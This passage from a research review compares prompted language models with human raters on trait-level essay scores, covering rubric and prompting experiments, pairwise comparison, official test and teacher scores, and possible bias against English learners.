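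The syntheses don't fill the gap. Favero and colleagues sorted the traits in their 29 collections by the aspect of argument quality each one measures. Clarity and structure appear in every collection with trait scores, while traits concerned with the writer's credibility, suitable style or emotional appeal are rare. The review covers studies that used ASAP task 8, the source of the one widely used set of voice scores, but it summarises agreement for each study rather than for each trait.

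Some researchers leave voice out of their results because only task 8 of ASAP has scores for it. *Prompt- and Trait Relation-aware Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring* (2023), which introduced ProTACT, omits both voice and style. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) includes task 8 and reports that, when Llama 4 Maverick was given three sample essays in its instructions, agreement was higher on task 8 than on task 7. The researchers attribute this to task 8's older students, longer essays and wider scale. These differences would affect every trait, so the result is weak evidence about voice in particular.

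Choi and colleagues still provide the clearest figures for a prompted model on voice. Llama 3.1 8B agreed poorly with the raters on this trait until it was given 20 human-scored essays as examples. These results cover only one small model on one narrative task.

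## Experiments that change the instructions or rubric

If a model scores the same essays under two sets of instructions and nothing else changes, any difference in agreement must come from the instructions. Asking about each trait separately, adding scored example essays and comparing essays in pairs have all raised agreement on individual traits, though not for every model. The evidence on shorter rubrics, rubrics that models rewrite themselves and added linguistic measurements concerns only overall scores. The best-known method scores essays trait by trait, but the evidence on it also concerns only overall scores.

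### Multi Trait Specialization

Lee, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring*, call their method Multi Trait Specialization (MTS). On ASAP it works like this:

1. ChatGPT condenses the human raters' guidelines into four traits and writes criteria for scoring each from 0 to 10. For task 1 the traits are clarity of position, supporting evidence, organisation, and style and audience awareness.
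2. The scoring model starts a new conversation for each trait, with instructions to judge only that trait.
3. It first lists quotations from the essay that bear on the trait and comments on how well written each one is.
4. It then receives the criteria and gives a score.
5. A program averages the four scores, pulls in outliers and stretches the averages to fill the scale.

If $\bar t$ is an essay's average and the scale runs from $a$ to $b$, the last step is

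$$\text{score} = a + (b-a)\,\frac{\bar t-\bar t_{\min}}{\bar t_{\max}-\bar t_{\min}}$$

The weakest essay in the set therefore gets the lowest possible score and the strongest gets the highest.

Lee and colleagues tested MTS on ASAP and on TOEFL11, a set of essays from the TOEFL English test that people labelled low, medium or high. The plain instructions asked for an explanation and then an overall score. In a third version, the model gave one overall score from 0 to 10, which the program rescaled as in MTS. The table gives the average QWK.

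| Model | ASAP, plain | ASAP, one score, rescaled | ASAP, MTS | TOEFL11, plain | TOEFL11, one score, rescaled | TOEFL11, MTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.407 | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.275 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.181 | 0.189 | 0.483 | 0.025 | 0.164 | 0.462 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.560 | 0.238 | 0.196 | 0.567 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.483 | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.375 | 0.496 | 0.587 |

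The largest QWK gains over plain instructions were 0.437 on TOEFL11, for the smaller Llama, and 0.355 on ASAP, for the larger one. ChatGPT gained only 0.023 on ASAP, and its QWK on task 8 fell from 0.527 to 0.157.

Rescaling a single score did more for ChatGPT on ASAP than the whole of MTS, and it accounts for over half of Mistral's gain on both collections. The traits seem to matter more for the Llama models. (The comparison is a little unfair to the single score, which sometimes varied so little that pulling in the outliers made every essay's score the same. Lee and colleagues counted those cases as a QWK of zero.)

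Another experiment added the parts of the method one at a time, using Llama 2 13B on ASAP. Scoring all four traits in one reply gave 0.306, using a separate conversation for each trait gave 0.492, and also collecting quotations before scoring gave 0.560. The last step is the closest these experiments come to testing explanation before scoring, but the versions with and without quotations both asked for some reasoning, so the gain mainly shows the value of looking for evidence first.

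Lee and colleagues used the trait scores only to produce the overall score and never compared them with human trait scores, so the gains don't show that the organisation score measures organisation. Agreement rose with the number of traits averaged, which they took as a sign that the traits complement one another. But agreement would also rise if each trait score were just a noisy estimate of the essay's overall quality. If each estimate has a correlation of 0.71 with overall quality and the errors are independent, the average of four has a correlation of 0.89.

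Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) also evaluated only overall scores in their replication, *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*. They tested four models small enough to run on a school's own computer. With rescaling, trait-by-trait scoring had a higher QWK than a single overall score for all four models, by 0.10 to 0.19. Without rescaling, it did slightly worse than a single score for the largest model (0.204 against 0.217), because that model gave nearly every trait between 2 and 4 out of 10. Rescaling raised the model's QWK to 0.388. Another model already used most of the scale, and rescaling lowered its QWK slightly.

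Rescaling within a set of essays has a drawback for teachers, because someone in a class of competent writers must get the lowest score. When Nguyen and colleagues took the minimum and maximum from 30 other essays instead, their best model's result fell by less than 0.03. But essay length alone, rescaled in the same way, reached 0.523 and beat every model in the study.

### Shorter and rewritten rubrics

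Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B agreed better with raters on most traits when it had only the trait names. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) compared a 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, and no rubric on all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays. The full rubric was better than the summary by less than 0.01 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, and the two did not differ significantly for GPT-4o-mini. All three models did worse with no rubric. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with more detail because it gave higher scores.

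Yoshida had no human trait scores to compare with, and the result may not carry over to traits. The summary covers organisation, examples, flow and language in one line per score level. That may be enough for an overall score, but it gives a model little help in choosing between a 3 and a 4 for organisation.

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, had models rewrite the rubric. In each of ten rounds, a model scored ten essays, received the human scores and drafted a new rubric, which replaced the old one if it raised QWK on 100 other essays. The final rubrics contained explicit rules about which features should lead to which score. Agreement improved for four of five models on ASAP task 1 but for only two of five on TOEFL11. In one comparison on task 1, the official rubric gave a QWK of 0.26, while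 a rubric refined from a single sentence gave 0.48.

The method needs 200 human-scored essays, and Harada and colleagues didn't test whether simply using those essays to adjust the model's scores would have worked as well. They too measured only overall scores.

### Rubric changes tested on each trait

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, did compare trait scores with human trait scores, on ASAP++ tasks 1, 4 and 6. They used Kendall's tau, which measures whether two scorers put essays in the same order:

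$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_h)(P-T_m)}}$$

Of the $P$ pairs of essays, $C$ is the number that the model and the human put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_h$ is the number of pairs in which the human gave both essays the same score, and $T_m$ is the same count for the model. Severity and scale compression don't affect tau, so rescaling can't raise it. A gain in tau means the model has become better at telling which essay the human would score higher.

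The models scored all traits in one request, then each trait in a separate request, and finally each trait separately with three scored example essays and more background. These are the results for task 1:

| Trait | GPT-4o, together | GPT-4o, separate | GPT-4o, with examples | Llama 3.1 70B, together | Llama 3.1 70B, separate | Llama 3.1 70B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
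| Organisation | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.524 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.455 | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.512 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

Over the three tasks there are 13 combinations of task and trait. Separate requests significantly improved Llama's agreement on 11 of them. For GPT-4o they helped on six and hurt on four, including conventions on task 1. (Separate requests are also a possible remedy for halo.)

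Examples and background helped GPT-4o on all 13 but Llama on only two, and they made Llama worse on organisation, word choice and sentence fluency in task 1. On that task, GPT-4o with the examples only roughly matched Llama without them.

Huynh and colleagues added the examples and the background together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. The background for task 1 told the model to look past errors that the student could have corrected with more time. That is an odd instruction for scoring conventions, yet GPT-4o improved most on that trait. The annotator's conventions scores were only weakly related to the number of errors, so GPT-4o may have moved closer to the annotator by giving errors less weight.

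The choice of examples is also a problem. One essay scored at the top on every trait, one in the middle and one low, so none of them showed that a well-organised essay can have poor spelling. With the examples, GPT-4o's trait scores also moved closer to its own overall scores. On task 1, tau between its trait and overall scores rose from 0.756 to 0.839, compared with 0.591 for the human scores. Huynh and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a consistent idea of quality, but it could equally mean that the traits have become harder to tell apart.

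The traits had no second annotator, so Huynh and colleagues could check the effect of human disagreement only on the overall scores in the original ASAP. On task 4, GPT-4o's tau was 0.687 for essays on which the two raters had agreed and 0.525 for the others. The difference was small on task 6 (0.659 and 0.642), and there was almost none on task 1 (0.450 and 0.454), perhaps because the reference score for task 1 combines both raters' scores.

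The contrast was sharper on a second dataset, in which three people had rated how well chatbots followed instructions. Tau was 0.792 where all three gave the same score, 0.559 where two did and 0.220 where all three differed. Part of this drop occurs because three different scores on a five-point scale always average between 2 and 4, and responses with averages that close together are harder to rank.

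### Scored example essays

Another test suggests that the value of examples depends on the model. In *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*, Kim and Jo (2024) had GPT-4 use scored essays to expand the short rubric for ASAP task 7, then gave models both the expanded rubric and the essays. GPT-3.5's average QWK over the four traits rose from 0.263 to about 0.45. GPT-4's went from 0.403 to between 0.400 and 0.435, depending on the version, and neither change was significant. GPT-4 did improve on organisation, from 0.454 to as much as 0.554, but its QWK for conventions stayed below 0.30.

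MADRAG, the system by Keramati and colleagues, selects different examples for each essay. For each trait, it finds the most similar scored essay at every score level. One copy of the model then writes arguments for the essay's strengths, and another writes arguments for its weaknesses. A third scores the essay using the arguments and the examples. The system needs no training, but it does need a collection of scored essays to search.

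The last column of the table gives the estimated QWK between a scorer as accurate as one human rater and the average of two raters. This estimate again treats QWK as a correlation.

| Trait | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | One human rater (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 7** | | | |
| Ideas | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Organisation | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Style | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Conventions | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
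| **Task 8** | | | |
| Ideas | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Organisation | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Voice | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Word choice | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Conventions | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

With this method, GPT-5 is about as accurate as a human rater on ideas, organisation and voice, though the encouraging result for voice comes from one narrative task. On word choice, sentence fluency and conventions, it does much worse than the older GPT-4o. Keramati and colleagues suggest that debate works better for judging broad arguments than for counting errors, and that examples help less when scores depend on surface errors. But GPT-4o matched a human rater on conventions in task 8 with the same debate and the same kind of examples. It seems more likely that GPT-5 applies a different, perhaps stricter, standard to language, though QWK alone isn't enough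 to confirm this.

MADRAG clearly helped GPT-3.5, whose QWK on task 7 was between 0.16 and 0.45 with the method, compared with between 0.05 and 0.10 with plain instructions in an earlier study. The main results don't show how GPT-5 performs with plain instructions, so it is unclear how much of its success at scoring ideas comes from MADRAG and how much from the model itself.

### Comparing essays in pairs

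Kim and Jo also had the models choose the better of two essays on each trait, and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a strength $\lambda$ for each essay:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \lambda_A-\lambda_B$$

Finally, they stretched the strengths to fit the rubric's scale. The table compares the resulting QWK with that of ordinary scoring from the rubric.

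| Trait | GPT-3.5, rubric | GPT-3.5, pairs | GPT-4, rubric | GPT-4, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 7** | | | | |
| Ideas | 0.399 | 0.545 | 0.566 | 0.635 |
| Organisation | 0.191 | 0.437 | 0.454 | 0.606 |
| Style | 0.271 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.595 |
| Conventions | 0.190 | 0.506 | 0.269 | 0.590 |
| **Task 8** | | | | |
| Ideas | 0.532 | 0.632 | 0.763 | 0.724 |
| Organisation | 0.470 | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.784 |
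| Voice | 0.633 | 0.670 | 0.743 | 0.731 |
| Word choice | 0.608 | 0.739 | 0.749 | 0.786 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.734 | 0.671 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| Conventions | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.686 | 0.672 |

For GPT-4, nearly all of the gain is on task 7, where the average rises from 0.40 to 0.61. On task 8 it rises only from 0.73 to 0.74. Kim and Jo point out that the task 8 rubric has about 540 words per trait and the task 7 rubric only 66, so comparison may help most when the rubric gives little detail. The two tasks also differ in the students' age, the length of the essays and the scoring scale.

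These figures are not directly comparable with those from other studies, because Kim and Jo tested only about 30 essays per trait and chose them to cover the score levels evenly, which widens the spread and raises QWK. For example, the two human raters' QWK for conventions on task 7 is 0.75 in this sample but 0.57 in the full collection. The even spread also favours the comparison method, which stretches its results over the whole scale, while the rubric scores were not adjusted in this way. Some of the comparison method's advantage may therefore come from rescaling. Kim and Jo report still higher values, up to 0.87, when they measure agreement with the average of the two raters on a finer scale, but part of that increase comes from the better reference score.

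Comparison also helped Llama 3.1 8B in experiments by Choi and colleagues, which used far more essays. This makes the evidence that comparison helps weak models fairly convincing, whatever the cause.

If the benefit comes from learning the raters' scale, a trained system should gain less, because it has already learned that scale. In *Pair2Score*, Hallaç and Oğul (2026) first trained a small Llama model to choose the better of two ELLIPSE essays and then trained it to give scores. They tried eight versions on each of grammar, vocabulary and syntax. Only four of the 24 results beat ordinary training, none by more than 0.006.

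The main practical obstacle to comparing essays in pairs is the number of comparisons. Thirty essays make 435 pairs, and a thousand make nearly half a million. Models can also favour whichever essay comes first. *LCES* (2025), a system by Shibata and Miyamura, uses only a sample of the pairs and presents each in both orders. If the two answers conflict, it counts the pair as a tie.

### Linguistic measurements

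*Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (Hou, Ciuba and Li, 2025) added ten measurements of the essay to the instructions and told the model that higher values usually go with higher grades. Nearly all of the measurements, including the numbers of words, sentences, nouns and characters, depend on length. On ASAP, Mistral 7B's average QWK rose from 0.454 to 0.492, while GPT-4's fell from 0.499 to 0.488. On ELLIPSE, Mistral's QWK rose from 0.454 to 0.468, and to 0.481 with only three of the measurements. ELLIPSE has human scores for six traits, but Hou and colleagues compared only the overall scores.

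Length has a much larger effect when it is added after the model has scored the essay. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* describes a formula that combines the average score from three models with essay length and uses 100 human-scored essays to set the scale. The formula raised QWK for overall scores from 0.621 to 0.758. All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3, and the formula raised it to a 4, closer to the human score of 5.

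Factoring essay length into every trait score would be a risky way to improve the scores, because the same length would push organisation, word choice and conventions up or down together. Agreement with the raters might rise on every trait while the differences between a student's traits became harder to see.

### Whether gains carry over to other models

Most of the large gains went to models that performed poorly at first, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Stronger models usually gained less from the same changes and sometimes got worse, although GPT-4 gained a lot from comparison on task 7. A school that changes its model therefore can't assume that its old instructions will still be the best ones.

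The newest models may need less help from the instructions, at least with overall scores. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, both with one ordinary set of instructions. The sample was only 50 essays, and the 95% interval for Fable runs from 0.59 to 0.85. Neither model was asked for trait scores, and GPT-5 is the most recent model with trait-level results in any of these experiments.

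## Comparisons with teachers and official test scorers

Many of the trait scores in research collections come from people hired for a study. A school considering a language model will want to know how closely its scores match those of teachers and official test raters, who score writing as part of their job. So far, the match varies with the model and the trait, and sometimes with the school.

### Official test scores

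In Massachusetts, trained raters score the written answers in the state's annual school tests. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the official scores with those of four prompted models. The English part of the study used 228 responses that students in grades 3 to 10 gave to 34 questions between 2021 and 2025. Each model received the question, the official rubric and example responses at different score levels.

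Each response has two official scores. The first, which Tian and colleagues call reading comprehension and analysis, covers understanding of the text, evidence and argument, and is the closest to an ideas trait. The second, written expression and conventions, combines organisation, clarity and correct language, so a low figure could come from any of the three.

| Model | Responses scored | Ideas: exact agreement | Ideas: QWK | Ideas: PRMSE | Written expression: exact agreement | Written expression: QWK | Written expression: PRMSE |
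|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 | 51.3% | 0.890 | 0.941 | 44.0% | 0.755 | 0.668 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 125 | 52.0% | 0.841 | 0.834 | 50.6% | 0.778 | 0.694 |
| GPT-5 | 128 | 40.6% | 0.785 | 0.755 | 30.9% | 0.495 | 0.231 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 110 | 26.4% | 0.564 | 0.295 | 26.6% | 0.393 | 0.201 |

The two Claude models pass the 0.70 threshold on both traits. GPT-5 passes it on ideas, but a teacher would learn very little about a particular student from its scores for written expression. GPT-5's PRMSE of 0.231 on that trait means that its squared errors are only 23% smaller than those of a scorer who gives every response the average score. Its typical error is about 1.5 points, compared with about 1.7 for that scorer.

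All four models do worse on written expression than on ideas. Tian and colleagues think this is because written expression requires a more holistic judgement. If that were the reason, the human raters should also be less consistent on it, and the published figures allow a rough check. A model's mean squared error against the human scores (RMSE²) has two parts:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (1-\text{PRMSE})\,\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

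Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_e^2$ is the raters' error. The four models' results fit this equation closely, with a rater error of about 0.40 for ideas and 0.13 for written expression. Two raters' scores would then correlate at about 0.86 on ideas and 0.95 on written expression. The raters seem to be more consistent on the trait that the models score worse, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Rater error could account for nearly three quarters of Sonnet 4's squared disagreement on ideas, but only about 6% of GPT-5's on written expression.

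GPT-5 may rank the responses better than its PRMSE suggests, because a constant offset in its scores also lowers PRMSE. But based on the same figures, removing an offset could not raise its QWK for written expression above about 0.67. Keramati and colleagues used different essays and instructions and also found GPT-5 much weaker on conventions than on ideas, so the pattern is probably not specific to one dataset.

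The study's main problem is missing data. Each model returned usable scores for only about half of the 228 English responses. Tian and colleagues say that timeouts were more common in English than in the other subjects, and they warn that models tend to fail on long or complicated responses. If so, the figures are too favourable. The models also didn't all score the same responses, and pooling questions with different scales may have raised every QWK.

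Five of the nine authors are affiliated with Colleague AI, a company that offers teachers an AI grading tool. They do publish the poor results, and they recommend that teachers keep the final say over grades.

Jordán, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, had small open models score five traits, in separate requests, on 48 officially scored GRE sample essays published by the Educational Testing Service. Going by the paper's verbal labels, QWK was between 0.41 and 0.80 on every trait. The official scores are only for overall quality. The human trait scores came from one author, who has experience grading GRE essays, so there is no second rater to compare with. Sample essays also tend to cover every score level, which raises QWK.

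### Content and language in teachers' scores

In a German study, the models agreed with teachers more closely on language than on content, the opposite of the pattern in Massachusetts. For *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues collected 20 stories by pupils in years 7 and 8, inspired by a Goethe ballad or Edward Hopper paintings. Thirty-seven teachers each scored about three stories from 1 to 6 on nine traits and overall quality. The reference score is the average from three to seven teachers. Each model scored every story ten times, and the researchers averaged the results.

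The table gives rank correlations with the teachers' scores for two of the five models, GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, followed by average scores.

| Trait | GPT-4o, correlation | o1, correlation | Teachers' average | GPT-4o's average | o1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language** | | | | | |
| Spelling and punctuation | 0.85 | 0.81 | 3.43 | 3.35 | 2.91 |
| Direct speech and inner monologue | 0.52 | 0.81 | 3.71 | 3.80 | 4.42 |
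| Imagery and description | 0.68 | 0.74 | 3.99 | 4.22 | 4.78 |
| Expression and sentence structure | 0.63 | 0.68 | 3.74 | 4.01 | 4.11 |
| **Content** | | | | | |
| Conclusion | 0.45 | 0.71 | 3.76 | 4.20 | 4.54 |
| Headline | 0.16 | 0.70 | 3.61 | 4.40 | 4.96 |
| Plot logic | 0.59 | 0.61 | 3.93 | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Main part | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3.77 | 4.38 | 4.78 |
| Introduction | 0.33 | 0.13 | 3.85 | 4.45 | 4.87 |
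| **Overall** | 0.58 | 0.74 | 3.65 | 4.34 | 4.41 |

The correlations average 0.76 for the language traits and 0.52 for the content traits with o1, and 0.67 and 0.38 with GPT-4o. With only 20 stories, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.61 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so most differences between single traits mean little. The gap between spelling and introductions is large enough to take more seriously.

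On average, the teachers rated plot logic half a point higher than spelling, while o1 rated it more than two points higher. Pupils shown o1's scores would think that their plots were excellent and their spelling poor, when the teachers saw only a small difference.

The models also weighed the traits differently in their overall scores. The teachers' overall scores depended heavily on the main part of the story, while GPT-4o's depended more on spelling and imagery. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* reports a similar difference in 505 English essays from Chinese high schools. Qwen favoured accurate grammar and sophisticated vocabulary, while the human raters tolerated minor errors and paid more attention to content and the essay's appearance on the page.

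Seßler and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and found almost no correlation with the teachers' scores on most traits. But both models' scores were inconsistent between runs, with an intraclass correlation of −0.04 for Llama and 0.01 for Mixtral, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for the OpenAI models. The set-up may have been faulty, since Llama 3 70B gave far more stable scores in a study of graduate students' writing.

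That study, *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025), used 141 literature reviews by 51 graduate students at Canadian universities who write English as a second language. Most reviews had scores from three people with experience teaching English, who rated each of nine criteria from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can give "reasonably good and generally reliable" assessments, but their results only partly support this.

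The next table covers GPT-4o and the three assessors who scored the most reviews. Here, GPT-4o scored each criterion in a separate request, which gave slightly better agreement than asking for all nine scores at once. The QWK columns are averages over the three assessors or pairs of assessors, and the last column is GPT-4o's average score minus the assessors' average.

| Criterion | QWK between assessors | QWK, GPT-4o and assessors | Difference in average score |
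|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | 0.43 | 0.32 | −0.3 |
| Use and citation of sources | 0.33 | 0.28 | −0.5 |
| Quality of key components | 0.27 | 0.14 | −1.4 |
| Logic of structure | 0.24 | 0.16 | −1.3 |
| Content and clarity of ideas | 0.26 | 0.19 | −1.1 |
| Flow of ideas | 0.28 | 0.11 | −1.4 |
| Use of connectors | 0.26 | 0.07 | −1.5 |
| Grammar and sentence structure | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.7 |
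| Academic vocabulary | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.8 |

GPT-4o agrees with the assessors nearly as well as they agree with one another on grammar, vocabulary and the use of sources, but less than half as well on flow and connectors. Overall agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), is between 0.25 and 0.41 for pairs of assessors and between −0.06 and 0.24 when an assessor is paired with a model.

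Wang and colleagues rely mostly on a different measure, agreement within one point, which makes the models look better because nearly all the scores are close to 7. By a rough calculation, a scorer who gave every review a 7 on every criterion would be within one point of one of these assessors about four times out of five. Their other evidence is that the models' scores change little when the instructions or settings are altered slightly, but this shows only that the scores are repeatable.

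Part of the low agreement is due to differences in severity. The assessor who scored all 141 reviews has a QWK of 0.09 with GPT-4o on connectors, and removing the difference in severity would raise it to about 0.18, which is still poor. The assessors aren't a very reliable standard, at least on structure, where two of them had a QWK of only 0.12 with each other. One assessor accidentally scored the same review twice, four days apart, and changed four of the nine scores by a point.

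The two studies used versions of GPT-4o released a few months apart, and the scoring errors went in opposite directions. GPT-4o scored plot logic in German 13-year-olds' writing 0.9 points too high on a six-point scale, and the logic of structure in graduate reviews 1.3 points too low on a ten-point scale. In the graduate reviews, it was also closer to the assessors' average on grammar than on structure, whereas Llama 3.1 70B was most severe on grammar and conventions when Kucia and colleagues tested it on ELLIPSE. Models are therefore not always strict on language and generous on content.

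### Scoring the parts of a trait

A model that has trouble with a broad trait like organisation might do better with narrower questions, such as whether the essay has a conclusion. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues tested this on the 225 middle-school responses that their subject experts had scored. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored eight sub-traits from 0 to 3, using a one-line description of each level.

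| Sub-trait | QWK between experts | QWK, model and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Conclusion | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Paragraphs | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Transitions | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Facts and quotations | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Explanation of main points | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Formal style | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Subject vocabulary | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The model falls furthest behind on introductions and conclusions, where the experts agreed with each other most, so vague criteria or poor reference scores can't explain the gap. Much of the disagreement is at the ends of the scale. The model gave a 0 to only 14% of the conclusions and 9% of the introductions that the experts scored 0. It almost never gave a 0 or a 3 for transitions.

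The passages the model highlighted as evidence suggest a reason. A response scored 0 usually has no conclusion, so the expert highlighted nothing. The model highlighted the entire response, perhaps because the request for a conclusion implied that there was one. Clearer instructions might help, such as telling the model to check first whether a conclusion exists.

The experts found it hardest to agree on subject vocabulary, where the model does almost as well as a second expert. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues had the model score every response ten times, and its scores differed by less than 0.3 points on average, so averaging several runs would do little to improve them.

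### Agreement at different universities

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far agreement carries over from one institution to another. It uses overall marks rather than trait scores, but it varies more conditions than the trait studies do. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, which lecturers had already marked as part of the degree.

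Each model first marked a fifth of the assignments with 27 versions of the instructions. The versions differed in how much of the rubric they included, what information they gave about the usual distribution of marks, and whether the model gave a mark directly, worked through the criteria one by one, or chose a degree class first. Each model then marked the remaining assignments with the version of the instructions that had worked best for it.

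| Model | QWK, Cambridge | QWK, Nottingham | QWK, Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.282 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.378 | 0.318 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the three models at Cambridge and the worst at the other two universities. Claude did best when told to choose a degree class first, and the other two did best when told to work through the criteria. The full rubric helped none of the models and made Gemini's marks clearly worse. Kucia and colleagues also found that a full rubric lowered agreement on most traits.

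The models' average error was 3.1 points larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. The gap would have shrunk by only 0.4 points if both universities had had the same mix of grades. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the lecturers' marking. Less consistent marking at one university would lower the models' agreement with the lecturers there. Corsi and colleagues couldn't measure the lecturers' consistency because each assignment had one agreed mark.

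All three models compressed the scale. When two assignments differed by 10 points in the lecturers' marks, the models' marks differed by about 3. Work that the lecturers had marked below 50 got nearly 12 points too many on average, and first-class work got about 12 too few. Telling the models to avoid compression did not improve any of them. Combining the three did not help either, because they all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with 19% if their errors had been unrelated. A school that uses a second model to check the first one's scores may therefore miss errors that both models make.

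The models' marks also depended more on measurable features of the writing than the lecturers' marks did. Vocabulary, length, sentence complexity and similar features, together with the university, explained 32% to 37% of the variance in each model's marks and 11% of the variance in the lecturers'. Essays with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models, but sentence complexity had no detectable association with the lecturers' marks.

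Here too, correcting the offset by adding 3.9 points to Claude's marks raised its QWK across all three universities from 0.39 to 0.46. For trait scores, each institution would need its own correction for each trait.

### The newest models

No published study seems to have compared trait scores from any model released since mid-2026 with human trait scores. The newest large models with such results are GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from late 2025. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 cover only overall scores. It is not known whether the latest models still have GPT-5's trouble with written expression.

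The most recent test involving traits, from September 2026, used four very small open models and had no human trait scores, so Nguyen and colleagues compared the models' trait scores with human overall scores. The correlation averaged 0.46 for clarity and focus, 0.32 for organisation and 0.27 for conventions. They reasonably expected conventions to come last, because overall scores should depend more on content. But human conventions scores for ASAP task 1 have a correlation of more than 0.6 with the overall scores, which suggests that the models also judged conventions badly. SmolLM2 reached 0.42 for conventions and the other three models were between 0.19 and 0.26, so the choice of model matters even among very small ones.

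### English learners and other student groups

There also seem to be no published trait scores from prompted models broken down by student group, such as English learners. The studies that compare groups use overall scores.

Tian and colleagues cite research by the Educational Testing Service in which ChatGPT scored Asian American students 1.1 points lower than human raters did on a six-point scale, and White, Black and Hispanic students 0.9 points lower. Most of the gap was therefore common to all four groups, and raising every score by 0.9 points would have left Asian American students 0.2 points below their human scores.

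*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examines TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 first languages, with 1,100 essays per language. A version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned for scoring gave lower scores to writers with East Asian first languages than to others in the same TOEFL band. However, the only bands are low, medium and high, so essays within one band can differ a good deal in quality, and some of the gap could reflect those differences.

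A model can sometimes guess a student's background from the essay. According to *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), scoring errors for non-native speakers grew when the model correctly identified them as non-native. The effect varied, and on one writing task it reversed. Leaving names and backgrounds out of the instructions may therefore not be enough to prevent bias.

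Overall scores could easily hide errors in trait scores. Suppose a model scores English learners a point too low on conventions and a point too high on ideas, but makes neither mistake with native speakers. The average error would be zero for both groups, but the learners would get the wrong advice about what to practise. Llama 3.1 70B's harsh scoring of conventions in ELLIPSE makes the low conventions scores in this example plausible, though ELLIPSE has no essays by native speakers for comparison.

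*Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for measuring bias in the scoring of multilingual learners' essays. A similar check on traits would compare learners and native speakers to whom human raters gave the same score on a trait, and test whether the model's average error differed between the two groups. It would need essays by both groups on the same writing tasks, and preferably two human raters for each trait.

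## Experiments that alter the essay

Students who organise their ideas well also tend to spell well and write more, so a model's organisation scores can match the raters' even if the model is responding to spelling or length. Researchers can test which of these affects the score by changing one thing in an essay and having the model score it again.

Reversing the order of the four sentences in the school-bus passage keeps every word and spelling error, but the student's second reason comes before the first, and the passage ends with a child waiting in the dark. A model that gives both versions the same score for organisation can't have based that score on the order of the ideas.

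### Eight changes to the same essays

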